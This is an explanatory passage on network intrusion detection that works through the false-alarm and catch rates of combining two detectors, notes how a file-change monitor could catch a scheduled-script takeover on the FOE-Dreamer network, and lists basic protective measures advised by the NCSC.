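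Independent detectors make false reports less convincing, but the defender must wait for the slower one. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of break-ins and each raise a false alarm in 5% of quiet periods. If their errors are independent and the defender acts only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.25%, but the defender catches only 81% of break-ins. If it acts on either alarm, it catches 99% but has nearly twice as many false alarms as with a single detector. Neither rule helps against real activity that an intruder stages as a distraction.

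A different kind of detector can also reveal attacks that the first one can't detect. On the FOE-Dreamer network, an intruder could gain administrative control by editing a script that the system runs on a schedule, and no alert appeared until the next scheduled run. No policy with the same observations could have responded earlier, but a detector that monitored the file for changes could have raised an alert immediately.

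Some protections don't depend on the response policy. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organizations to remove unnecessary connections to the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours, protect administrator accounts and keep tested backups. The defender doesn't have to make decisions about a server that an intruder can't reach, and a tested backup limits the damage when the defender makes a wrong decision.
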